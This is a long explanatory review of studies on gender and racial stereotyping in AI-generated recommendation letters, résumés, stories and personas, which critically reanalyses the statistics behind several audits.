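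| Model and measure | Women: invented text scores lower | Men: invented text scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, formality | 1.00 | near 0 |
| ChatGPT, positivity | 1.00 | near 0 |
| ChatGPT, agency | near 0 | 1.00 |
| Alpaca, formality | near 0 | 1.00 |
| Alpaca, positivity | 0.99 | near 0 |
| Alpaca, agency | near 0 | 1.00 |

In a one-sided test, a p-value near 0 is strong evidence of a difference in the expected direction. A value around 0.5 suggests no difference, and a value near 1 is strong evidence of a difference in the opposite direction.

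Wan and colleagues treated each value near 0 as a sign that the model had amplified its bias. They reported, for example, that ChatGPT's inventions for women were significantly less agentic than the full letters. That is correct, but the 1.00 next to that value means that the inventions for men were less agentic too. In every row of the table, the invented text differed from the full letters in the same direction for both genders.

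Filler would explain the result for agency even if the model applied no stereotype. A performer's biography mostly lists roles and awards, so the sentences in the letter that it supports are mostly about achievements. Filler more often describes the person as a pleasant colleague. The invented part of a letter would therefore tend to be less agentic than the letter as a whole, whoever the letter was for.

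Amplification means that the gap between men and women is wider in the invented text than in the supported text. Suppose that half the sentences in each letter are invented, and that 70% of the supported sentences are agentic for men and 66% for women, a gap of 4 points. The invented half could then look like any of these:

| Effect of invention | Invented text agentic, men | Invented text agentic, women | Gap |
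|---|---|---|---|
| Gap stays the same | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Gap widens | 55% | 43% | 12 points |
| Gap narrows | 48% | 47% | 1 point |

In all three cases, the invented text is less agentic than the full letter for both genders. With thousands of letters, Wan and colleagues' tests would give a p-value near 0 for women and near 1 for men in each case, so the tests can't distinguish a model that amplifies its bias from one that reduces it.

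A better test would use this quantity:

amplification = (men's score − women's score in invented text) − (men's score − women's score in supported text)

Researchers could still compute it for each pair of letters and test whether the average is above zero, because Wan and colleagues released their data.

The gap in the full letters is real regardless of its cause. The model could have invented different praise, picked different facts from the same biography, or described the same facts in different words.

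### How readers respond to warm wording

Most of the evidence on whether such wording matters comes from letters written by people. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) analysed 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in a university psychology department. Letters for women contained more communal words and letters for men contained more agentic adjectives, even after controlling for publications, honours and teaching experience.

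Madera and colleagues then removed the names and genders from the letters and had six psychology professors rate how hireable each applicant seemed. Other things being equal, applicants whose letters were one standard deviation more communal in language were rated 0.28 standard deviations lower (β = −0.28). Agentic language had no significant effect (β = 0.09), and the professors didn't rate the women significantly lower overall.

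This evidence is useful, but it doesn't come from an experiment on wording. A recommender may write about an applicant's kindness because there is little research to praise, and the professors may have noticed the lack of research. The communal score also counted words such as "husband", "colleagues" and "they", so it is unclear which words hurt applicants. The professors were judging candidates for an imaginary research post, and warmth might well help an applicant for a job that involves caring for people.

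This study involved neither medical applicants nor real hiring decisions, although Wan and colleagues cite it as showing that gendered letters gave men a higher match rate for medical residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors train.

The professors' ratings also matter for how researchers score generated letters. Wan and colleagues' classifier labels every sentence either agentic or communal, so a letter with a smaller share of agentic sentences has a larger share of communal ones. If readers penalise communal language but are largely indifferent to agentic language, measuring the two separately would be better.

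Readers may also prefer letters that AI has polished. *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), describes a small test at West Virginia University. Ten faculty members rated letters for seven residency applicants without knowing that AI had rewritten some of them, and they preferred the AI versions overall.

This kind of wording can also affect software that reads applications. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that language models acting as recruiters rated women 0.82 points lower when a job posting used agentic rather than communal language, while men's ratings didn't change significantly. The wording was in the posting, so the result is only suggestive for reference letters.

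It is also uncertain how biased human letter-writers are, which matters because they are the alternative to ChatGPT. *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) examined 886 letters for chemistry and biochemistry jobs and found more similarities than differences between letters for men and letters for women. For medical residency letters, the review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* cites one study that found no significant differences by gender or race and another that found differences by gender. In more than 600,000 university applications, *letters of recommendation by high school counselors* found that the letters' length and content differed between nearly all demographic groups, before adjusting for other characteristics of the students and schools.

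### Later audits

Later audits scored whole letters without separating the invented sentences, so they don't settle the question of amplification. They do cover race, use a better classifier and include a newer version of ChatGPT.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, first checked the old classifier on their test sentences. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 92% for a new classifier they trained. Counting words from a list was right only 47% of the time, because many agentic or communal sentences contain none of the listed words. The comparison somewhat favours the new classifier, because ChatGPT wrote the test sentences in the same way as its training sentences. The old classifier had scored about 90% on its own test set.

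The gender gap remained when Wan and Chang rescored the letters based on biographies with a different classifier. In these letters, 57.5% of sentences were agentic for men and 55.2% for women, a difference of one sentence in every 43, or roughly one for every few letters.

Wan and Chang also generated new letters from prompts that stated only a person's name, age, race, gender and occupation. The gap was about twice as wide:

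| Letters | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women |
|---|---|---|
| Written from biographies | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| ChatGPT, no biography | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3, no biography | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Mistral, no biography | 53.1% | 47.7% |

Models also wrote the letters in the top row, which Wan and Chang use as a stand-in for human writing because they could find no large public collection of real letters. The table therefore contains no evidence about human bias and can't support their conclusion that models are more biased than people. It is more interesting as a sign that facts reduce the bias, as one would expect if stereotypes fill the gaps where facts are missing. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the people described also differed.

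Race made a difference in all three models. White people's letters had the highest share of agentic sentences and Black people's had the lowest, although some of the differences between the other groups were tiny:

| Model | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57.5% | 55.0% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3 | 60.6% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 54.6% |
| Mistral | 51.6% | 51.2% | 50.4% | 48.5% |

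The gaps were wider when race and gender were considered together. In Llama 3's letters, 62.9% of sentences about White men were agentic, compared with 52.7% of those about Black women. Black women had the lowest share in both Llama 3's and ChatGPT's letters, while Hispanic women did in Mistral's. The prompts stated each person's race outright, which few real recommenders would do, so the effect might be smaller if a prompt gave only a name.

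In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of names alone. Research assistants collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT, which was running GPT-3.5 at the time. They used 100 historically male and 100 historically female names with six prompts, such as a request for a letter supporting someone for an early career award. Software counted agentic and communal words separately.

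The communal side of the stereotype appeared fairly consistently. Letters for women had more communal language, or more of the words that guides advise recommenders to avoid, for four of the six prompts. They mentioned social connections such as family and friends more often for five of the six.

The difference in agentic language was not consistent. Women's letters had less of it than men's when the prompt was for an early career award or a "kind colleague" award, but more with longer, more detailed versions of the same two prompts. When Kaplan and colleagues generated 100 letters each for Mary and James, Mary's were both more communal and more agentic. An audit that used only one of these prompts could have reported a bias in either direction. Still, if Madera and colleagues are right about readers, the difference in communal language is more worrying.

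Some audits are too small to be informative. *Bias Perpetuates Bias* bases its conclusions about surgeons' letters on six examples, three for each gender. *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that ChatGPT's letters for fictional students varied with details as small as a last name. Faculty members also tried to identify each applicant's race and gender from the letter. This extra step is useful because if they can't, the differences may be too subtle to affect a decision.

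*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of a newer model. In October 2025, ChatGPT-5.0 wrote letters from 30 descriptions of applicants for orthopaedic surgery residencies, using each description once with the name Hannah and once with the name Eric. Agentic words made up 2.1% of the women's letters and 2.2% of the men's, and communal words made up about 0.9% of both. Neither difference was close to statistically significant.

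Mao and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT's letters contain "systematic" gender differences is stronger than their data support. Women's letters did contain more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. But the study made 30 such comparisons, so one or two would probably be significant by chance, and none of the three differences would survive a standard correction for multiple tests. None of them reappeared when the applicant was called Alex and only the pronouns changed. In that version women's letters had more "prosocial" words instead, a difference that would not survive correction either.

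The data don't rule out a similar gap in the newer model's letters, though. With 30 pairs, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the agency gap in the GPT-3.5 letters. It could easily have missed a gap as large as GPT-3.5's.

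## Invented careers in generated résumés

Unlike a reference letter, a résumé consists mostly of facts. A model given only a name has to make up dates, employers, universities and job titles, and researchers can count these without first deciding which words sound warm.

The models were asked to invent these résumés, so only a pattern across many of them can be faulted. Two audits found stereotyped patterns, although some of the gaps are smaller or less general than summaries usually suggest.

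An early test showed that a name can strongly affect the choice of job. For *BAD*, Koh, Plata and Chai (2023) had ChatGPT write 240 sample résumés, 30 for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. ChatGPT made 54% of the men software engineers, but 20% of the women and none of the White women. It put 63% of the women and 34% of the men in marketing. All 240 people had at least a bachelor's degree.

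Koh and colleagues measured Asian men's overrepresentation in software engineering at 2.2 times the average in the résumés, compared with more than 8 times in the real workforce. ChatGPT used so few kinds of job that the résumé figure couldn't have reached 8 even if all 30 Asian men had been software engineers, so the lower figure doesn't show that ChatGPT softens stereotypes.

### A career from a name

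Armstrong and colleagues ran a larger and more careful test with GPT-3.5. They told the model that the person "is applying for a position in the United States" and asked for education, skills and up to three jobs with exact dates. They didn't mention an occupation. They generated ten résumés for each of the 32 names, 320 in total.

The researchers also requested 80 résumés for applicants called "anonymous" or "anonymized". Most of these had placeholders and no dates, so they were left out of the analysis. Adding a name was enough to make the model fill in a career, even though a name doesn't indicate where someone worked or studied.

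Armstrong and colleagues report that women's résumés had 16 fewer months of work experience than men's (p = 0.022). However, their regression also has separate terms for women in each of the other racial groups. In a regression like this, the main figure for women normally describes only the baseline group, which here appears to be White people. Combining the terms gives these averages:

| Names | Men's experience | Women's experience | Gap |
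|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.0 months | 49.7 months | 16.3 months |
| Black | 59.1 months | 53.7 months | 5.4 months |
| Hispanic | 57.2 months | 53.3 months | 3.9 months |
| Asian | 48.3 months | 50.4 months | −2.1 months |

The average gap across the four groups is about 6 months, not 16. Women's experience hardly varied by race, while White men had far more experience than any other group, so one could equally describe the result as a bonus for White men.

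The sample is too small to show which description is better. Each cell of the table is based on 40 résumés and only four names. The 95% confidence interval for the White gap runs from about 2 to 30 months, and none of the other gaps differs significantly from it, although the Asian gap comes close (p = 0.06). Women's jobs were also less senior in every group except Asian names, but that result was not quite significant either (p = 0.071).

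Part of the gap in experience may come from the jobs GPT-3.5 assigned. It gave most of the computing and engineering jobs to men, especially Asian men, and most of the administrative, business and retail jobs to women. If sample résumés for shop assistants tend to have shorter histories than those for engineers, the model would give women less experience even if it treated men and women in the same job alike. No Black applicant got an engineering job, but there were only 23 such jobs in the set.

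The researchers also looked for a bias against mothers. Earlier audits had found that employers discriminate against mothers, so a model might plausibly give women career breaks as long as a maternity leave. The résumés contained many nine-month gaps, but these were not significantly more common for women. Most were the school year between two summer internships, and 94% of the résumés included an internship.

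The model gave every applicant, whatever their name, a bachelor's degree and no higher one. All had graduated between 2010 and 2022, with a median of 2018, and nobody worked in health care, manufacturing or food service. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the model learned from sample résumés that people post online to help students find a first job. A comparison between names can't detect this distortion because it affects all names equally. But a 55-year-old who never went to college would have to correct much more of such a résumé than a recent graduate would.

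### Foreign degrees and a green card

Armstrong and colleagues had tried to avoid names that suggest immigrants. For each group other than White, two of the four first names and surnames for each gender sounded "Anglo" and two sounded "ethnic", according to the list they used. GPT-3.5 nevertheless added details that suggested immigration, and it did so almost entirely for Hispanic and Asian names:

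| Names | Languages | Work and study abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | Spanish on 65% of résumés | 3 of 80 résumés, in Mexico |
| Asian | Some language information on 45% | 15 of 80 résumés, in Asia |
| White and Black | Usually none | None |

One résumé for a Hispanic woman included a section that appeared on no other résumé, which read "United States work authorization: Green Card holder." A green card lets a foreign citizen live and work in the United States permanently, so the model had invented an immigration status as well as a career.

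The languages listed on the résumés are weaker evidence of a stereotype about immigrants than the foreign degrees are, because many people born in the United States speak Spanish and employers often value it. The groups differed partly in how their résumés presented English. When a White or Black applicant had a second language, it was usually Spanish at an intermediate level, with English marked as native or fluent. Armstrong and colleagues report that Asian and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to seem to be non-native speakers of English.

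Work and study abroad are harder to explain away but were much rarer, appearing in about 19% of the Asian résumés and about 4% of the Hispanic ones. A typical Hispanic applicant in this audit had an entirely American education and career, along with a line about Spanish.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these differences. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts in each group with those expected if race made no difference, gave p < 0.001 for languages and for foreign experience. But the test treats all 320 résumés as independent, and each group of 80 came from only eight names. The Asian names included Kenji Yoshida and Pheng Chan, and the countries on those résumés included Japan and Cambodia. If two or three names like these accounted for most of the 15 foreign careers, the result would be weaker evidence about Asian names in general. Armstrong and colleagues don't break the count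 down by name.

### Smaller differences in scoring

In a separate study, Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score résumés instead of writing them. They took ten résumés from a public database, one for each of ten occupations, and had university careers advisers improve them. They used three prompts, one for an overall rating, one for the likelihood of an interview and one for the likelihood of hiring. The model scored each résumé from 1 to 100 under all 32 names, 50 times per name with each prompt, for a total of 48,000 scores.

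With the rating prompt, White names scored 0.8 points higher than Hispanic names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 1.1 higher than Asian names. With the interview prompt, women scored 0.3 points lower than men, a difference just short of statistical significance. With the hiring prompt, results did not differ significantly overall by race or gender.

Even the racial gaps may be overstated. The regression apparently also controlled for the share of each occupation's workers who belong to the applicant's racial group. This share averages 73% for White people and between 10% and 14% for the other groups, so it closely tracks whether the applicant is White. Its coefficient was negative, which offsets most of the advantage for White names. Once this effect is counted, White names are only about 0.2 points ahead of Asian names and within 0.1 points of Black and Hispanic names.

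Armstrong and colleagues say that writing résumés revealed more and larger biases than scoring them. For gender, one can check this by expressing each gap in standard deviations. The interview gap of 0.3 points is about 0.06 standard deviations, while the gap in invented experience is about 0.25 on average and 0.68 for White names.

They conclude that the biases were latent in the model and that the usual scoring tests missed them. A more basic difference between the tasks is that scoring prompts contain a full career history and writing prompts don't, so the writing test may be a poor guide to how a model scores real applicants. Audits such as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measure that scoring directly with matched résumés.

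### Younger women with less experience

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used the same 32 names with a later model, GPT-4o mini. They also specified the occupation, so the model's choice of job could no longer cause a gap in experience. The 54 occupations ranged from astronaut and chief executive to dressmaker and art student. In every prompt, they asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, the total years of relevant experience and a list of skills.

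The audit had three conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt contained | Résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The occupation | 2,700 |
| Control with gender | The occupation and a request to state the applicant's gender | 2,700 |
| Treatment | The occupation and one of the 32 names | 34,560 |

In the treatment condition, women were 1.6 years younger than men on average. They had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience.

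Both men's and women's names changed the result. Compared with nameless applicants for the same occupation in the control condition, women were younger and less experienced, and men were older and more experienced. If the model had treated nameless applicants as men, only the women's names would have had an effect.

The exact size of the age gap is slightly uncertain. Guilbeault and colleagues write that they controlled for both occupation and name, but each name belongs to only one gender, so an ordinary regression can't hold the name constant while changing the gender. This problem doesn't arise in the condition where the model chose the name and gender itself. Men in that condition were 1.3 years older than women in the same occupation, which suggests the main result is about right.

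American résumés don't usually state a date of birth, so someone who asked for a normal résumé could infer the age gap only from the graduation date and the length of the career.

### Comparison with the census

Guilbeault and colleagues studied age partly because they could compare it with official figures. US census data show no clear difference in age between working women and working men from 2009 onward. In 2023 there was almost no correlation (−0.05) between an occupation's share of women and the median age of its workers.

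This is good evidence against the base-rate objection, but the available figures don't give ages by both gender and occupation, so female cardiologists, for example, could still be younger than male ones. The figures also cover age rather than experience. Women who take time off to raise children may have fewer years of experience than men of the same age, so the 0.92-year gap in experience could be closer to reality than the age gap is.

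The model more likely learned the age gap from the internet than from the workforce. In the same paper, Guilbeault and colleagues examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men in every collection. Among celebrities pictured on the film site IMDb, whose true ages they knew, the women actually were younger than the men, by 6.5 years.

Text showed the same association. The researchers measured how closely an older language model, GPT-2 Large, linked each of 3,495 social categories with men and with old age, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.87. For example, "intern" was associated with being young and female, and "chairman of the board" with being old and male. A model trained on such text could reproduce its averages accurately and still be wrong about ordinary workers.

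### When the model scored its own résumés

In the second phase, GPT-4o mini rated the quality of all these résumés and their fit with the job from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher (r = 0.27). Much of this correlation probably reflects differences between occupations, because with occupation and name held constant, each extra year of age was associated with an increase of only 0.04 points.

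Guilbeault and colleagues report that scores rose with age, and rose faster for men, but that young women scored higher than young men. The disadvantage for women was therefore concentrated among older applicants. News reports made this result sound more dramatic. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, ChatGPT ranked women as less qualified than men.

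The size of the effect follows from the two main figures. If women are 1.6 years younger and each year is worth 0.04 points, then:

difference in score = 1.6 × 0.04 ≈ 0.06 points out of 100

This is the average amount women would lose because the model made them younger. The gap in experience shouldn't be added to it, because the value of a year of age already includes the experience that usually comes with it.

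A difference of 0.06 points is tiny compared with the random variation in scores, which in Armstrong and colleagues' study was typically about 4 or 5 points between runs on the same résumé. It can hardly matter to a recruiter who reads the résumés and uses the score as a rough guide.

It could matter a little if software applied a strict cut-off to a very large number of people. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the women's average is 0.064 points lower:

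| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of the men | 5,000 | 4,949 |
| Top 5% of the men | 500 | 487 |

With the stricter cut-off, women's chances fall by about 2.6% relative to men's. An employer with a hundred applicants would almost never see a difference, but a screening service that handles millions could turn away thousands of women because of it.

The interaction between age and gender may be more important. With each year of age, men's scores rose by about 0.04 points relative to women's. If, for example, men and women scored the same at 45, men would score 0.6 points higher than women at 60 and 0.6 points lower at 30. These differences are about ten times the average effect of the age gap, so an average over all ages can hide most of the bias.

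A year of missing experience might also do more harm when the cut-off is a minimum number of years. Many job advertisements set one, and software can reject anyone below it. If a model gives a man five years of experience and a woman four, a five-year minimum excludes her however well the rest of her résumé scores. This could only happen to a real applicant who left the length of their career to the model and didn't correct it.

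The model wrote a different résumé each time, so the older applicants in the scoring phase may also have had better skills and more impressive jobs. A strict audit study would have used one résumé and changed only the date of birth. The value of 0.04 points per year therefore describes how score varied with age in these résumés, and might not be what an applicant would gain from being a year older.

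### What image searches did to people's estimates

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether online images affect people's beliefs about age. They recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, of whom 459 completed the task, and randomly assigned them to two groups.

One group searched Google Images for pictures of occupations. After uploading a picture, each participant labelled the person's gender and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, then estimated ages for the same occupations. For each occupation, they also stated which gender they thought was more common and the ideal age for a new hire.

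For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. These differences imply a gap of about 2.4 years. Guilbeault and colleagues also report a direct gap of 5.46 years between the two kinds of picture, which they say holds the occupation constant. This larger gap is hard to reconcile with the smaller figures.

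Neither number measures how much the search itself changed people's minds, because participants chose their own pictures and already tended to think of workers in female-dominated jobs as younger. In the control group, age estimates were 2.15 years lower for occupations that people thought of as mostly female. The image search widened this gap by 0.84 years. One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) attributes the whole 5.46 years to Google, but 0.84 years is the better estimate of how much the search amplified the stereotype.

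The control group also recommended younger hires for the occupations they associated with women (r = 0.58). This may partly reflect the choice of occupations, which included fashion model and professional dancer as well as chief executive and professor. The experiment supports the idea that distorted portrayals can influence beliefs, but none of the participants saw a résumé, so it does not show that a generated résumé would influence an employer.

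### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either audit on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for the age gap comes only from GPT-4o mini, and the evidence for the foreign degrees comes only from GPT-3.5. Both are now well behind the best models, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

Guilbeault and colleagues used the names from Armstrong and colleagues' study but didn't analyse race. Their published data include about 8,600 résumés with Hispanic names and as many with Asian names. Counting the foreign universities in these résumés would show, without a new experiment, whether the pattern survived in a later model and whether it depended on a few names.

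The closest recent study, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), was conducted in German. It combined each of 30 real profiles from a job-matching service with 40 names, half German and half Turkish. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several versions of Qwen 3 then turned them into résumés. The profiles listed skills and preferences but no employers, institutions or dates, and the prompt included an instruction to make realistic assumptions where details were missing. This is closer to ordinary use than prompting with only a name, because the applicant supplies some facts and the model invents the rest.

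Leininger and colleagues then removed the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones and trained a simple classifier to guess the applicant's gender from the remaining words. The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 87.7% for Gemini and 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The words that distinguished men's résumés from women's were mostly not stereotypes. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use the gendered equivalent, and Gemini tended to use *Profi* ("professional"). Qwen associated men with sport and with being "goal oriented", but the researchers found no consistent gender difference in agentic and communal language across the models. The high accuracy therefore shows that the résumés differed detectably by gender,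 but it doesn't show that the women's were worse.

The classifier could hardly distinguish Turkish names from German ones. Its accuracy was 50.0% for GPT-4o mini, 52.1% for Gemini and at most 56.6% for any version of Qwen. These models therefore probably did not routinely give Turkish applicants a foreign background.

But accuracy is a poor measure of rare inventions. In Armstrong and colleagues' audit, 19% of the résumés for Asian names mentioned a foreign university, and none of those for White names did. If the Turkish and German résumés had differed by as much, a classifier that relied on this detail would be right only about 59% of the time. At the 4% rate for Hispanic names, it would be right 52% of the time, about the same as the result for Gemini. The words the actual classifier picked up included "mother tongue", usually in "Turkish (mother tongue)", and "exchange", as in intercultural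 exchange.

Leininger and colleagues set every applicant's age at 40 and didn't compare the lengths of the invented careers, so their study can't show whether newer models still give women less experience.

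## Invented characters, survey respondents and patients

In the résumé audits, researchers supplied a name and the model made up a career to go with it. When someone asks for a story, a survey respondent or a practice case for medical students, the model has to make up the person as well. These people are invented on request, so the descriptions don't misrepresent any particular person.

Stereotyped patterns can be much stronger in invented characters, survey respondents and patients than in letters and résumés, and they appear in models released as recently as 2026. They matter most when someone treats the invented people as a sample of real ones.

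### Stories whose prompts name no group

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (full version titled *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues used prompts that didn't include a name or a group, as most audits do. In late 2023, they ran each of 100 prompts 1,000 times on ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, collecting 500,000 short stories in total.

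The prompts were about school, work and personal relationships, and described people only as "American". In half of them, no character had power over another, as in a story about a student who excels in science class. The other half had a dominant and a subordinate character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

The stories rarely stated a character's race, so the researchers estimated it from first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters. Of the voters called Maria, 72.3% had registered as Hispanic. Each Maria in a story therefore added 0.723 to the Hispanic total and the remaining 0.277 to the totals for other groups.

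To measure omission, they used the stories without a power difference and computed:

representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the US population

White people are about 59.3% of the population but made up 71.0% of the characters in ChatGPT 3.5's school stories, about 1.2 times their population share. In PaLM 2's relationship stories they made up 84.1%, or 1.4 times their share. Other racial groups typically appeared at between 0.22 and 0.66 times their share.

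This measures only the characters' names. A model that named every character John would score 88% White, and these models reused a few names heavily. Nearly one in six of the successful students was named Sarah. Part of the omission may therefore come from a lack of variety in the names.

The results for subordination are more striking. For these, Shieh and colleagues used the stories with two unequal characters:

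subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters ÷ group's share of dominant characters

A ratio of 1 means the group appears equally often in both roles. In workplace stories, the ratio for Asian women was 3.75. In school stories, the ratio was 0.45 for Asian women, who were more often the star, and 7.70 for Asian men.

Counts of single names show the same thing more plainly. These are from the school stories of all five models, with 75,000 stories of each type:

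| Name | Successful student, alone | Star who helps another student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | – |

The struggling student was named Maria in about 18% of the stories that had such a character. According to *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Claude alone cast Juan as the struggling student 1,380 times and as the star student once.

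Shieh and colleagues report that characters from some groups were hundreds or thousands of times more likely to be subordinate than dominant. Those figures apply only to distinctive names, and they are so large because there were almost no dominant characters. The ratios also don't show how common the pattern is. Juan appeared thousands of times, but Ahmed was the struggling student in fewer than 2 stories per thousand.

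The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. In the two-person prompts that the paper prints, "American" describes only the dominant character, as in "an American software developer who mentors a new employee". A model could reasonably infer that the other person is probably foreign. The school results fit this explanation, since Jamal, a name associated with Black Americans, had a much lower ratio than Juan or Ahmed. But in the workplace stories Jamal was subordinate 154 times and dominant once, so the wording can't fully explain the results.

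To study stereotyping, the researchers read samples of stories and coded the themes. Characters with Hispanic, Asian and Middle Eastern names were often foreigners. In one of Claude's stories, John helps Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, with her Spanish, even though it is her native language. Like the green card on the generated résumé, Maria's move is an immigration history invented to go with a name, but here the model had also chosen the name. Of 13 stories that mentioned an Inuit character, 12 were about a sick patient.

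Coding text by hand can catch things that counting would miss, but readers' own expectations can affect how they code it. The paper describes a character called Jamal as a "single father of three", while the story it prints calls him only "a father of three".

### Stereotypes in 23 newer models

The five models in that study are now old. In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues tested 23 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the researchers work at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding faults. They have published their stories, code and ratings, so others can check them.

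Each model wrote a story for every combination of 79 descriptions and 36 situations in ten languages, about 650,000 stories in total. The description fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and the model made up the rest. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's religion, education, job and other attributes. Le Jeune and colleagues looked for pairs of attributes that went together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

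lift = share of characters with attribute B among those with attribute A ÷ share with attribute B among all characters

Suppose 10% of all characters work in business, finance or law, but 24% of Jewish characters do. The lift is 24% divided by 10%, or 2.4. The researchers kept only associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. The association between Jewish characters and these jobs met both criteria in nine models, where its lift was about 2.4.

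A panel of 247 people in Britain rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, with about eight people rating each one. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Across all languages, the models produced 784 associations, 118 of them harmful. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and more capable models did no better.

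The harmful associations varied. Ten models linked high incomes with being Jewish, which is an old prejudice. All 23 linked non-binary people with the arts, conservatives with retirement, and poor health with disability. The panel also rated the last two as harmful, although many people would consider them mild or true. Some associations had an average rating of only about 3, presumably because the raters disagreed sharply. The finding that every model produces harmful stereotypes is therefore less alarming than it sounds, though the results don't suggest that the problem has been solved.

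The threshold for lift also excludes many gender stereotypes. Women make up 60% of GPT-5.4's characters, so the highest possible lift for "woman" is 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. Even if GPT-5.4 made every administrative assistant a woman, the association would not meet the threshold.

Le Jeune and colleagues also had the 23 models rate the associations. The models' ratings agreed fairly well with the panel's (a rank correlation of 0.62). According to Giskard's summary of the study, every model generated associations that the same model rated as harmful.

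A model can recognise a stereotyped pattern when someone describes it and still produce it one story at a time. The rating task described a pattern across many stories in one sentence, for example that characters with low incomes had little education more often than other characters did. A model writing about one poor man who left school early is given no such sentence, and there is nothing wrong with the story on its own.

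Many of the associations depended on the language of the prompt. When the researchers analysed each language separately, about half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for instance, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. An audit in English alone would miss many of these associations, and a British panel may not recognise some stereotypes that readers elsewhere would find offensive.

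### Animals with no gender to get wrong

Talking animals don't exist, so there is no real base rate for them, and stories about them are a fairly pure test of what a model invents by default. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study in which six models continued sentences such as "And then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.'" The researchers used seven animals and four settings and collected 23,800 responses.

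In these, 57% of the characters were neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. About 95% of the characters with a gender were therefore male. Cats were female more often than any other animal, but still only 7% of the time. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its characters male, while Olmo 3 made 85% neutral and 12% male.

In an earlier project, people who completed the same kind of story also made each animal male more often than female. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that developers have unintentionally removed almost all female characters by using neutral wording to avoid gender bias. Her explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained most of the models.

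The gender a model defaults to evidently depends on the task. GPT-5.4 wrote mostly about women in *StereoTales*, but the closely related GPT-5.1 hardly ever made an animal female.

### Flattering descriptions of groups

When a prompt names a group, the response can be stereotyped without containing any unkind words. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 90 descriptions from each model for each of 15 combinations of race and gender.

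They then searched for the words that set each group apart from a default group, using White people as the default for race and men as the default for gender. For every word they computed:

z = (log-odds of the word in the group's descriptions − log-odds in the default group's) ÷ standard error

A word counted if its z-score was above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. For Asian women, a word had to exceed that threshold in comparisons with both White people and men, so that it reflected more than race or gender alone.

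The words for White people were mostly plain physical ones, such as "blue", "fair" and "blonde". Asian women were described as "petite" and "delicate", Latina women as "vibrant" and "curvy", and Black women as having "strength" and "resilience". None of the top words was negative. The pattern also appeared in short stories, where "martial arts" was distinctive of Asian characters.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise is still harmful because it reduces people to their group. The notion of the strong Black woman, for example, has been linked to psychological distress. The prompt gives the model only a race and a gender, which may explain why it describes skin and hair. That is a weaker explanation for the mentions of resilience, which isn't a feature of any race.

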